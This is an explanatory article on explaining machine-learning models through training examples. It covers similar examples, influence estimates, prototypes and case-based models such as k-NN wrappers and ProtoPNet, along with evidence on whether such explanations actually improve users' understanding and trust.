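# Explaining a model through its training examples: how the methods work and whether they help users

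## What it means to explain a model by its training examples

Example-based explanation explains what a machine learning model does by showing people some of its training data. A doctor who asks why a program flagged a scan might see scans from its training data with the same finding. This approach is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable. Many of the field's methods instead score parts of the input, such as the words of a review or the regions of a photo, by how much each contributed to the output.

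The models discussed here are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for good values of those numbers. It requires training examples, which for an image classifier are photos with correct labels, and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples by using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many times. The gradient of a single example's loss therefore encodes how a training step on that example would change the model.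 *Select or Project?* (2026) explains that a whole family of explanation methods builds on this fact.

A neural network computes intermediate lists of numbers between its input and its output. Any of these lists can serve as the input's representation, and researchers often use the last one before the output. If two photos have nearly the same representation, the rest of the calculation is nearly the same for both, however different they look to a person.

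An ordinary neural network doesn't keep its training examples after training ends. Their effects are mixed together in its parameters, and it doesn't look up any example when it computes an output. So we can't simply read off from the model which examples explain an output, and we first have to decide what that question means.

### Three answers for one photo

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers explained why it mistook a husky on snow for a wolf by highlighting regions of the photo, but training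 photos could also explain the mistake, in at least three ways.

The simplest method is to show the training photos most like the husky photo. A program computes the representation of the husky photo and of all 20 training photos, measures the distance from the husky photo to each of the others, and displays the nearest few. These are called similar examples, and here they would presumably be photos of wolves on snow.

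Or one can look for the photos without which the answer would have been different. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) puts this as a counterfactual question: how would the prediction change if somebody altered or removed a particular training example? The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example and compare, which gives its leave-one-out effect. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, write the score as a difference of losses on the photo under study:

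score = (loss of the model trained without the example) − (loss of the model trained with everything)

These methods measure the loss against the true label, so a training example that pushes the model away from that label gets a negative score. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says this typically happens when the model represents the example as similar to the test photo but the example's label names another class. Suppose a model mistakes a husky for a wolf. It gives "husky" a probability of 0.2, a loss of 1.61, and a model retrained without one photo of a wolf in snow gives it 0.25, a loss of 1.39. That photo's score is −0.22, but the retrained model in this made-up case still answers "wolf". Removing one photo seldom changes the answer when others have a similar effect, so influence is a matter of degree. Retraining once per example takes far too much compute for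 large models, so most methods estimate the effect. Influence functions are the best-known estimate.

The remaining approach shows a handful of photos that represent everything the model calls a wolf, rather than focusing on this husky. These photos are called prototypes. Some methods add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Here, five photos of wolves on snow would be a fair set of prototypes. The most useful criticism would be a wolf on grass, but the training set contains none. Another limitation is that most methods choose prototypes without using the model, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in their survey of the field, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. Prototypes chosen this way summarise the data, which the model may divide differently.

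Similar photos and leave-one-out effects, as described so far, give local explanations, which concern a single output. Prototypes aim to give a global explanation, which covers how the model behaves over many inputs. However, the kind of example does not determine whether an explanation is local or global. Poché and colleagues note that one can also ask which training examples mattered most to the model in general, which gives a global explanation.

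### Similar is not the same as influential

For the snowy husky, the similar photos and the influential ones might well be the same wolves, so the two are easy to confuse, but in general they differ. *LoRIF* (2026) directly compares methods for finding each on language models. One method, RepSim, picked the training texts whose representations lay closest to a query. Another, LoGRA, used gradients. RepSim scored higher when a language model judged how relevant the chosen texts were to the query. But the gradient-based methods did better on a second test, which trained the model for one additional step on the chosen texts and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. These results show that a text's apparent relevance to a query is different from its effect on the model. They don't show which texts originally produced the answer, because an extra training step is only a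 stand-in for removing a text and retraining.

Factual questions give a clearer test, because a relevant text can be defined exactly as one that states the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that even for the largest model tested, an extra training step on texts that state a fact raised the probability of the right answer much less than a step on texts that an influence method picked. The two sets of texts overlapped more as model size and the amount of training increased. Larger models may therefore bring similarity and influence closer together, but the two still differed in the largest model tested.

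The field uses the word "attribution" for both similarity and influence. Quanda's documentation page *What is Training Data Attribution?* counts methods that retrieve similar examples as training data attribution, along with methods that estimate the effect of removing an example. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses "attribution" for retrieval by similarity, but states explicitly that this makes no claim about influence. It is safer to keep the term for scores of an example's effect on the model, because a user who reads that an output is "attributed" to a photo will almost certainly take this as a causal claim.

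Methods also differ in whether the examples take part in the decision. In everything described so far, the classifier had already made its decision before a second procedure searched for photos, which makes the explanation post-hoc. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a standard arrangement they call a twin system. A neural network makes a prediction, such as the price of a house, and a separate module searches the same dataset for houses that resemble it on the features the network gave weight to. A case-based model instead computes its output by comparing the input with stored examples.

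One way to tell them apart is to imagine deleting a displayed photo from storage. A case-based model's output may change, but a neural network with a post-hoc explainer will give the same output, and only the display will change. Faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model actually does, is therefore a more pressing worry for post-hoc examples. Keane and Kenny raise this concern about twin systems, whose success depends partly on whether the extracted feature weights reflect the network's function.

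### From single answers to the whole model

The run on 60 further photos showed that this classifier calls more or less anything on snow a wolf. A person who has seen the nearest training photos for one husky, all of them snowy, will be tempted to conclude the same, but no explanation of a single output could have established it.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, measured how badly inferring a general rule from one explained case can fail. Their explanations were scores for words, not training examples, but the inference is the same. A model that classified film reviews as positive or negative gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 in one sentence. The natural generalisation, that words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more, held 3.1% of the time across the whole dataset. To make the rule right about 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range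 to run from −0.01 to 1, which made the rule almost uninformative. Another plausible generalisation, that the model ignores filler words such as "for", did better but still failed for over a third of them.

Local explanations can still help users understand a model as a whole. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) argues that accumulated local evidence can gradually reveal a model's general tendencies, which seems right if the cases are well chosen. *Why Should I Trust You?* offers some evidence that the choice matters. In its experiment, crowd workers saw explanations for a few documents and decided which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. They picked the better classifier more often when an algorithm had selected documents that together covered the important features than when the documents were random. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) similarly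 argues that examples have to help the user grasp a category or a boundary, and that random ones may not help at all. Even with a well-chosen set, the reader has to infer the general rule, and somebody still has to test that rule on inputs outside the set.

### What "helping users understand" can mean

Claims that examples help people understand a model conflate at least four outcomes, and an experiment that measures one of them provides little evidence about the others.

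Someone who understands the wolf classifier should be able to predict its output. For example, they should predict that it will label a new photo of a wolf on grass "husky". Researchers call this simulatability, and they usually test it on inputs the person hasn't seen before.

Spotting errors is a different skill. The person either judges whether the model's answer for a given photo is wrong or names a flaw in the model. People who know dogs will catch the misclassified husky without understanding why the model failed, so success may reflect knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of the model.

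Then there is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This can call for less trust, as it did with the wolf classifier, and the 27 graduate students in that experiment did come to trust the model less. Before they saw explanations, 10 of them trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same ten photos twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so part of the change could come from the second look. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes the trust people report in a questionnaire from the trust they demonstrate by relying on a system, which matters when interpreting such numbers.

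Perceived understanding, the last of the four, is how well people say they understand the model. It is the easiest to measure, since a rating scale is enough, and it can rise without the others changing. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations of all kinds and found positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on objective understanding.

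People can feel they understand a model better without actually understanding it better, partly because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises Rozenblit and Keil's work on this illusion. Ordinary use doesn't correct it, because people can read an explanation without having to predict anything. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found the illusion with explanations of single outputs, again in the form of feature scores. In a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants used these explanations to form a picture of the whole model, and their sense of understanding dropped once the researchers examined it.

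Examples may be especially prone to this, because the reader supplies the reason for the resemblance. In a simple case from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person assumes that the model matched them by colour when it used shape. The person with the snowy wolves can make the same mistake by attributing the match to the animals' fur, and leave satisfied. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people faulty mental models and unwarranted trust.

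### Why people expected examples to help

The case for explaining a model by examples starts from the way people routinely handle a new situation by recalling an old one. Poché and colleagues mention the player who approaches an unfamiliar video game with habits from similar games. Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, built systems that retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise it where it doesn't fit, and keep the result for next time. Its advocates considered such systems naturally transparent because experts also argue from precedent. Examples also need no technical vocabulary. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes similar and prototypical examples among twelve forms of explanation that people can read without knowing anything about machine learning.

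The fact that people think in cases shows only that they will find cases easy to understand. The cases they are shown may not reflect the model's actual reasons, and people may draw the wrong lesson from them. Only experiments with people can settle whether they draw the right one.

In 2019, hardly any studies had adequately tested with users whether cases make models more interpretable. Between January and March of that year, Keane and Kenny searched Google Scholar for systems that pair a neural network with case-based reasoning to provide explanations. They checked 1,102 results by title and abstract, examined 379 papers more closely and read 90 in full. In a passage headed "The Embarrassment of User Testing", they reported that fewer than five papers contained an adequate test. That is very few even compared with the 34 papers that described such systems. Those 34 are a fairer baseline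 than the 1,102 results, many of which had nothing to do with the question.

That count is more than seven years old and covers only one part of the field. Later counts for explainable AI as a whole vary widely depending on how papers are counted. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started from 18,254 papers and found human studies in 128, or 0.7%. They looked for human testing only in papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned it, so they must have missed some. A survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five tested with users. For methods that trace outputs to influential training data, Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier work that had asked actual users what they needed.

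## Similar examples shown after the decision

Showing similar examples requires no change to the model. A program runs every training example through the trained network once and stores the representations. For each new input, it then finds the k nearest stored representations (a k-nearest-neighbour search) and displays the corresponding examples with their labels.

In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed showing similar examples to explain a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. According to Keane and Kenny, the method looked for past patients who produced similar numbers in the network's hidden layer, which lies between input and output. It measured similarity by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Caruana and colleagues reported no detailed results and no trials with users.

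The method has changed little since. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025) retrieves the ten study participants nearest to a new one and shows how their cognitive scores changed over up to six years of follow-up visits. A doctor can then see what happened to comparable people, which is useful even if the doctor has no interest in how the model works.

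### The distance decides which case appears

Suppose a model predicts house prices from two features, the distance to the city centre in kilometres and the number of rooms. The new house is at (3, 3), and two training examples, houses A and B, are at (3, 6) and (5, 3). B is nearer in raw distance, at 2 compared with 3 for A. But suppose the model's predictions depend heavily on location and hardly at all on rooms, so we multiply the squared differences by 2 for location and by 0.1 for rooms. A then scores 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and B scores 2 × 2² = 8, which makes A nearer. A is therefore the better guide to what the model did, even though B is the better match for somebody who cares about rooms.

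The weights have to come from the model. Around 1999, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology calculated a feature's weight by setting that feature to zero in every training example and averaging how much the network's prediction changed. This gives the same weights for every input, which is a problem if a feature matters for some inputs and not for others.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, computed separate feature weights for each input. Their network estimated blood alcohol from a person's body weight, gender, last meal, units drunk and time spent drinking. The program altered these features one at a time and ran the network on each altered case. It then fitted a linear model to the predictions, counting the cases nearest the original most heavily, and used the size of each coefficient as that feature's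 weight in the search for similar examples. The two men in their example needed different weights, because all five features mattered for the one who had drunk 9.9 units, with the amount drunk mattering most, while only the amount mattered for the one who had drunk nothing. The second result is correct, since body weight can't change the blood alcohol of someone with no alcohol in him. Weerts (2019) called this distance measure intuitive but noted that nobody had tested its usefulness empirically.

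Kenny and Keane, who surveyed twin systems, also built and tested some. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), they searched for training examples with similar feature contributions instead of similar feature values. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. A neural network has no such fixed weight for each feature, so they estimated the contributions with existing techniques that trace an output back through the network. For images, they treated the numbers in a late layer as the features. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with Caruana's more common approach of searching on activations, which measure how strongly each feature is present rather than how much it counted towards the predicted class.

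To compare these schemes, Kenny and Keane made predictions from the nearest neighbours and counted how often these matched the network's. For simple networks on seven tabular datasets, agreement averaged 0.911 without weights, 0.933 with Nugent and Cunningham's method and 0.990 with the best contribution method. For image networks, it rose from 0.849 to 0.996. These results exclude training examples that the network misclassified. With those examples left in, agreement was lower but the methods ranked in much the same order.

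These numbers are less impressive than they look because high agreement is partly built into the method. The contributions to an output roughly add up to that output, so a search on contributions already includes the network's prediction. The test also doesn't show whether the retrieved case resembles the input in the ways that led the network to its prediction. Kenny and Keane say their method is closer to justifying an output than to showing how the network reached it.

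Still, the retrieved cases can be informative. When their network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, the three nearest training images were all zeros that looked like sixes. These images make the mistake understandable and show a developer where to look in the data.

### Testing similarity measures without users

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied three tests to 14 measures, using image, text and tabular data. The paper presented the tests as minimal requirements, so a measure could pass them and still give poor explanations.

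One test checks whether the measure depends on the model by ranking the training examples by similarity to an input twice, once using the trained network and once using a network with random parameters. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure does not reflect what the model learned. Another test checks whether the most similar training example belongs to the class that the model predicted. A third test merges the original classes at random into two groups, trains a model to tell the groups apart, and checks whether the most similar example comes from the same original class as the input. If cats and trucks are both in group A, a truck is a poor explanation for why the model put a cat in A. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that with C equally common classes, a randomly chosen example has a 1 in C chance of passing either class test.

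Average pass rates for some of the measures were as follows.

| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
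| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last measure, the cosine similarity of gradients. It compares the gradient of the loss on the input, computed with the predicted label in place of the true one, to the gradient of the loss on each training example. Two examples are alike if they would push the parameters in the same direction. The cosine depends only on direction, whereas the dot product also grows with the length of the gradients, and that difference explains most of the gap between them. Take an input with gradient (1, 0) and two training examples with gradients (1, 0.1) and (3, 10). The first points almost the same way as the input, with a cosine of 0.995 against 0.29 for the second. Yet the second has the larger dot product, 3 to 1, because its gradient is longer. On a dataset of small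 photos, Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with very large gradients kept turning up as the explanation for inputs of all classes. Influence functions have the same weakness, since they too are a kind of dot product.

The near-perfect 0.996 can also be explained by the measure's use of the labels. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the model's errors on them, where an error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, the second factor is +1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ, so the same-class test largely checks that the measure includes the labels. The test on merged classes is more informative, because the error factor alone did no better than chance on it. The cosine of gradients still scored highest there, but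 only narrowly, and its pass rate varied by about 0.2 either way. Caruana's choice, distance in the last hidden layer, did no better than comparing raw inputs, possibly because the last layer keeps little beyond what it needs to separate the two groups.

It is debatable whether a good explanation should pass the class tests. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will conclude that the model is broken and stop using it, even when it is right. They acknowledge that this is an argument for plausibility. If the network represents the cat as similar to dogs, a measure that leaves out the dogs makes the explanation more convincing but less faithful. The low scores of influence functions also don't show that they estimate influence badly, because an influential example can come from another class. Of the three tests, only the one with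 random parameters is relevant to faithfulness. It rules out measures that ignore the model but doesn't show that the others describe it correctly. Poché and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it was still unclear whether any one approach was best.

### Cases other than the nearest

A search for the nearest training examples always returns something, so where data are sparse it can return cases that have little to do with the input. A display that shows only pictures and labels gives no warning of this. *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology* (2020) proposes treating close neighbours of the same class as a sign of high confidence, neighbours of mixed classes as a sign of low confidence, and an empty region as a sign of insufficient training.

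A training example that closely resembles the input may still be weak support for the model's decision. Suppose a model judges a man to be over the drink-driving limit after six units. A similar man who drank six units and was over the limit supports this, but one who drank only five and was still over supports it better. Researchers in case-based reasoning call the five-unit example an a fortiori case. According to Nugent and Cunningham, Doyle and colleagues argued in 2004 that cases between the input and the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, are more convincing than the nearest one. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, also want cases selected for how well they explain.

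Poché and colleagues define a related type, the semi-factual, as the most distant training example that still gets the same prediction. Taken literally, this definition could select a man who drank twenty units, who is far from the input but in the direction away from the decision boundary, and so explains nothing. A semi-factual helps explain the prediction only if it lies towards the boundary.

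The nearest unlike neighbour explains a decision by contrast. It is the closest training example to which the model gives a different answer. Kenny and Keane found that the nearest unlike neighbour of a handwritten 4 was a 9, and the visible difference was the gap at the top of the 4. But the neighbour usually differs from the input in several ways at once. Some methods therefore edit it until few differences remain, as Keane and colleagues describe. The result is easier to read but is no longer a training example.

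*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) combines contrast with variety. In its opening example, a model correctly marks a text message as spam. The four training messages with the highest influence scores are near copies of one another, so the user learns only that texts like this had the label "spam". AIDE also uses influence scores, but it requires the chosen examples to be close to the input and different from each other. The closeness requirement addresses the known tendency of mislabelled and ambiguous training examples to score highly for almost any input.

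AIDE then sorts the examples by label and by whether they support or oppose the prediction. If the model predicts that a text is spam, supporting spam messages suggest why it is. Ordinary messages can also support the prediction by helping the model learn what ordinary texts look like, and these suggest why the text isn't ordinary. Opposing ordinary messages suggest why the text might be harmless, and opposing spam messages suggest why it might not be spam. AIDE shows supporting examples with both labels for a prediction that seems correct, supporting spam and opposing ordinary messages for an ambiguous one, and all four kinds for a wrong one.

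This division makes sense for a developer who knows the right answer. A user who needs the explanation to find out whether the model is right can't know which display to ask for, and the choice of display may itself suggest an answer.

### Marking what two cases share

None of these selection rules shows the reader why two cases count as alike. Nugent and Cunningham already added a short text to each retrieved case, for example that the other person drank for longer and that this lowered his blood alcohol. *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) marks the shared features instead. The method compares an input with the nearest of a small set of prototypes. For each of the two, it scores how important each feature was to the model's prediction, squares the scores and scales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies the two scores for each feature and marks every feature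 whose product is above average.

In the house example, suppose location, rooms and age have importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the new house and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the prototype. The products are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.04. Only location's product is above the average of about 0.12, so the method marks only location. When comparing one patient in a real diabetes dataset with her prototype, the method marked glucose, age and a family history score.

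A marked feature mattered in both cases, but its values needn't be close. That patient was 36 and her prototype 51. Squaring removes the sign, so a feature can be marked even if it raised the prediction in one case and lowered it in the other. McSherry warned in 2003, in work that Nugent and Cunningham discuss, that users shown a case without explanation may take a feature as evidence for a prediction when it is evidence against it. Marking the feature without its sign could make that mistake more likely. A follow-up paper, *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), makes the treatment of signs optional and tries other ways of combining the scores. One subtracts the difference between the two importances from 1, which gives the top score even to a feature that mattered in neither case.

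The 2025 paper claims better user comprehension, but its experiments measure accuracy and which features get marked, without testing users. For images, *Advancing Post-hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) links several distinct parts of a test photo to the training cases that explain them. In its user study, cases with highlighting affected how correct people felt ambiguous classifications were, but cases without it did not.

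## Models that decide by comparing with examples

A case-based model computes its output by comparing the input with training examples, so the comparison is known to play a part in the decision. Marking what two cases have in common doesn't establish that. The simplest case-based model is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN). It runs the same search as the post-hoc methods, but outputs the most common label among the k examples it retrieves. If k is 5 and three of the five nearest messages are spam, the output is "spam". Some versions give closer neighbours more weight.

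### Nearest neighbours on top of a neural network

On its own, k-NN is usually less accurate than a neural network, partly because distances between raw pixels or word counts reflect meaning poorly. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) combine the two. They train a network on a task as usual, then fit a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, to the representation just before the network's last layer. The wrapper box then makes the predictions.

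The methods tried were k-NN, a decision tree and L-means. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives each input the majority label of the training examples in its group. L-means divides the training examples into two or three clusters and gives each input the label of the nearest cluster.

With three language models and two tasks (recognising toxic statements and judging how one sentence relates logically to another), k-NN changed accuracy by less than 1% in either direction. The alternatives sometimes did worse. On one model's representations, the decision tree caught almost 12% fewer of the toxic statements, and L-means lost up to 2.8% in accuracy on the sentence pairs.

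A wrapper box's examples explain its own predictions, not the original network's, and the two can differ. Su and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the wrapper, so anyone who wants faithful examples has to use its predictions too.

Designers must also decide how many examples to show. A cluster can contain thousands, more than anyone will read. Showing only some of them makes the explanation incomplete, while basing the prediction on fewer examples may make the prediction less accurate. The few examples shown can even contradict the prediction. Suppose the five nearest statements, in order of distance, are benign, benign, toxic, toxic and toxic. The model predicts "toxic", but most of the nearest three are benign. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority matches the prediction. This is less confusing, but it hides how close the vote was.

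An example can also contribute to a prediction without being decisive. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. For k-NN on toxic statements, the sets they found had a median size of 211 examples. When a neighbour is removed, the next nearest example replaces it and often has the same label.

### Prototypes for parts of an image

Two birds can have similar heads and different wings, so comparing whole photos is crude. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of photos. They trained it on 200 bird species with ten prototypes for each species, where a prototype is a small patch of a training photo, such as a head or a wing.

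ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, which turns a photo into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell contains a list of numbers that represents one patch. For every prototype, the model computes the squared distance d² to each cell, keeps the smallest and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The model then multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species and converts the totals into probabilities.

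In an example from the paper, a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With only these two prototypes and those weights, the clay-coloured sparrow's total would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow's total would be 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. That would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%.

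Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. Two extra terms in the loss reward the model when some patch of each photo lies near a prototype of the right species and when patches lie far from the prototypes of other species. The resulting prototypes are lists of numbers that may not match any real patch, so the second stage replaces each one with the representation of the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species. The third stage readjusts the weights.

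After the replacement, the model compares new photos with exactly that patch's numbers, so a program can justifiably display the patch as the prototype. Chen and colleagues report accuracy "comparable" to that of the same network without prototypes. A combination of several ProtoPNets was about as accurate as some of the best image classifiers of the time, but the reader then has several sets of prototypes to inspect.

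A survey of this family of models, *This looks like what?* (2025), lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last step is a simple weighted sum, the sum uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but researchers have to test whether the prototypes are meaningful to a person.

### Prototypes for text

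*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to whole sentences. Its model decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. The language model BART-large turns the sentence into a representation, the model measures the distance from this representation to each of 20 prototypes, and a weighted sum of the distances gives the answer. Training pulls each prototype towards at least one training sentence and each training sentence towards at least one prototype.

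Ordinary sentences are hard to represent this way, because they mainly share an absence of propaganda. Das and colleagues gave them their own prototype and trained it separately from the other 19. They also rescaled the distances, because otherwise the prototypes clustered around the same few sentences. Before rescaling, the five training sentences nearest to each prototype included only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100, so nearly every explanation would have looked the same. Rescaling raised the number to 88.

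ProtoTEx and BART-large both scored 0.75 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes. Using k-NN on BART-large's representations gave 0.67, a much larger drop than Su and colleagues found for k-NN. They had first trained each network on the task, which may explain the difference.

The claim by Das and colleagues that ProtoTEx's explanations are faithful by design is truer of the prototypes than of the sentences that users see. ProtoTEx never replaces its prototypes with real training sentences. To explain an answer, it shows the training sentence nearest to each of the most influential prototypes. These sentences illustrate the prototypes but, unlike the neighbours in k-NN, are not used to compute the answer. Deleting one from storage would change the explanation but not the answer, just as with a post-hoc explanation.

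### The dispute over soundness

Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues that developers shouldn't explain a model by showing similar cases unless the model is k-NN or something close to it. An explanation is sound if everything it conveys about the model is true. In Dodge's view, showing similar cases implies that the model decides by comparing with them, which is false of most models. According to figures from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, at most 3.3% of submissions in 2021 used k-NN. Leake (2022) replied to Dodge in *Case-Based Explanation*.

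A display of training cases misdescribes an ordinary neural network if it implies that the model made its decision because of those cases. It can be accurate if it implies only that the model represents them as the most similar to the input, and twin systems aim to ensure this by selecting cases according to the model's own reasoning. According to Leake, any relevant case can help someone judge whether an answer is right, but only cases tied to the model's reasoning can justify trust in the system.

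Besides the conjecture itself, Dodge gives four arguments, some of which would also count against k-NN. One is that users seem to dislike cases. In two studies, people rated them as less fair than other explanations. In a third, by van der Waa and colleagues, examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong and did not improve their performance. Leake answers that the lower ratings come largely from tasks such as car insurance, where luck plays a large part. Two similar drivers needn't have similar accident records, so one driver's accident is a poor reason to charge the other more. Leake expects cases to work better for tasks such as predicting house prices. This is a fair reply about the ratings, but it doesn't address van der Waa's result, which is about how examples affected people's decisions.

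Su and colleagues offer a different defence, that none of the case-based systems in studies with unfavourable ratings gave faithful explanations. But people usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, so it isn't clear that they would have rated faithful cases higher.

Dodge also objects to the reliance on distance. Two cases a given distance apart may get the same decision far from the decision boundary but opposite decisions near it. Missing features make this worse, because two drivers who look alike in the data may differ in how much they drink. Leake grants both points but replies that researchers in case-based reasoning have built workable similarity measures in many fields, and that a system can explain its measure along with the case. Measuring similarity in the model's own representation also helps if the aim is to explain the model, but none of these approaches can supply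 features missing from the data.

Examples can also be weak evidence for a decision. A few examples can't prove a general claim, and Dodge says that cases describe the setting of a decision without justifying it. They may even count against it. An earlier study by Dodge and colleagues used a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations gave the number of people in the training data whose features were identical to the defendant's and the share of them who had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these people had the label that the explanation was supposed to support.

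A better similarity measure wouldn't have helped here, though people often cite such failures as a reason to use one. People with identical records are at distance zero under any measure that uses the same features. The cases contradict the prediction because people with the same record go on to do different things, and because the model also learned from people with other records. This makes the cases a poor justification for the prediction, but a reader may still want to know that most people with this exact record did not do what the model predicts.

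Leake accepts that cases aren't proof but argues that they can be useful evidence. If similar problems in a field tend to have similar solutions, a reliable old case gives some assurance about the new answer. A reader who knows the field can use the case to check the answer. If the way the case is selected follows the model's own reasoning, the case also reveals something about the model.

The remaining argument is a practical one, that a program can't show training data it can't access or mustn't reveal. Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Dodge asks whether someone whose delivery was botched by a robot should be able to see other people's deliveries. Leake agrees that privacy needs more research but notes that other explanations also have drawbacks, such as exposing trade secrets. The limits on access and disclosure apply equally to built-in and post-hoc examples.

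Measurement can settle part of the dispute. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines consistency as the chance that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Suppose one stored photo is the nearest neighbour of 100 inputs, and the model calls 90 of them wolves and 10 huskies. Consistency is 0.9 for each input called a wolf and 0.1 for each one called a husky, which averages to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A related measure, sufficiency, measures whether all inputs to which an explanation applies get the same prediction, including those that received a different explanation. For a nearest-neighbour explanation, this requires a rule for when a stored example applies, for instance whenever an input lies within a set distance of it.

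These measures grade soundness on a scale, and the result depends on the inputs a system receives in use. They only compare predictions, though, so a case could score well even if it resembles the input for reasons that do not affect the model's prediction.

### What built-in examples leave unexplained

Making the comparison part of the model ensures that it affects the decision, but a person may not see the same resemblance as the model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This looks like that... does it?* (2021) that ProtoPNet's similarity does not correspond to similarity of meaning, and that somebody could exploit the mismatch. Two heads can match in colour, texture or shape, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining the prototypes themselves,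 which adds a post-hoc explanation to the built-in one.

The evidence may not even come from the highlighted patch. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested prototype models built on vision transformers, a newer type of image network in which all patches exchange information. By the time such a model compares a bird's head with a prototype, the head's representation also contains information about the rest of the photo. When Tomczyk and colleagues processed each highlighted region alone, the accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Retraining the model under the same restriction raised its accuracy to only 54.3%.

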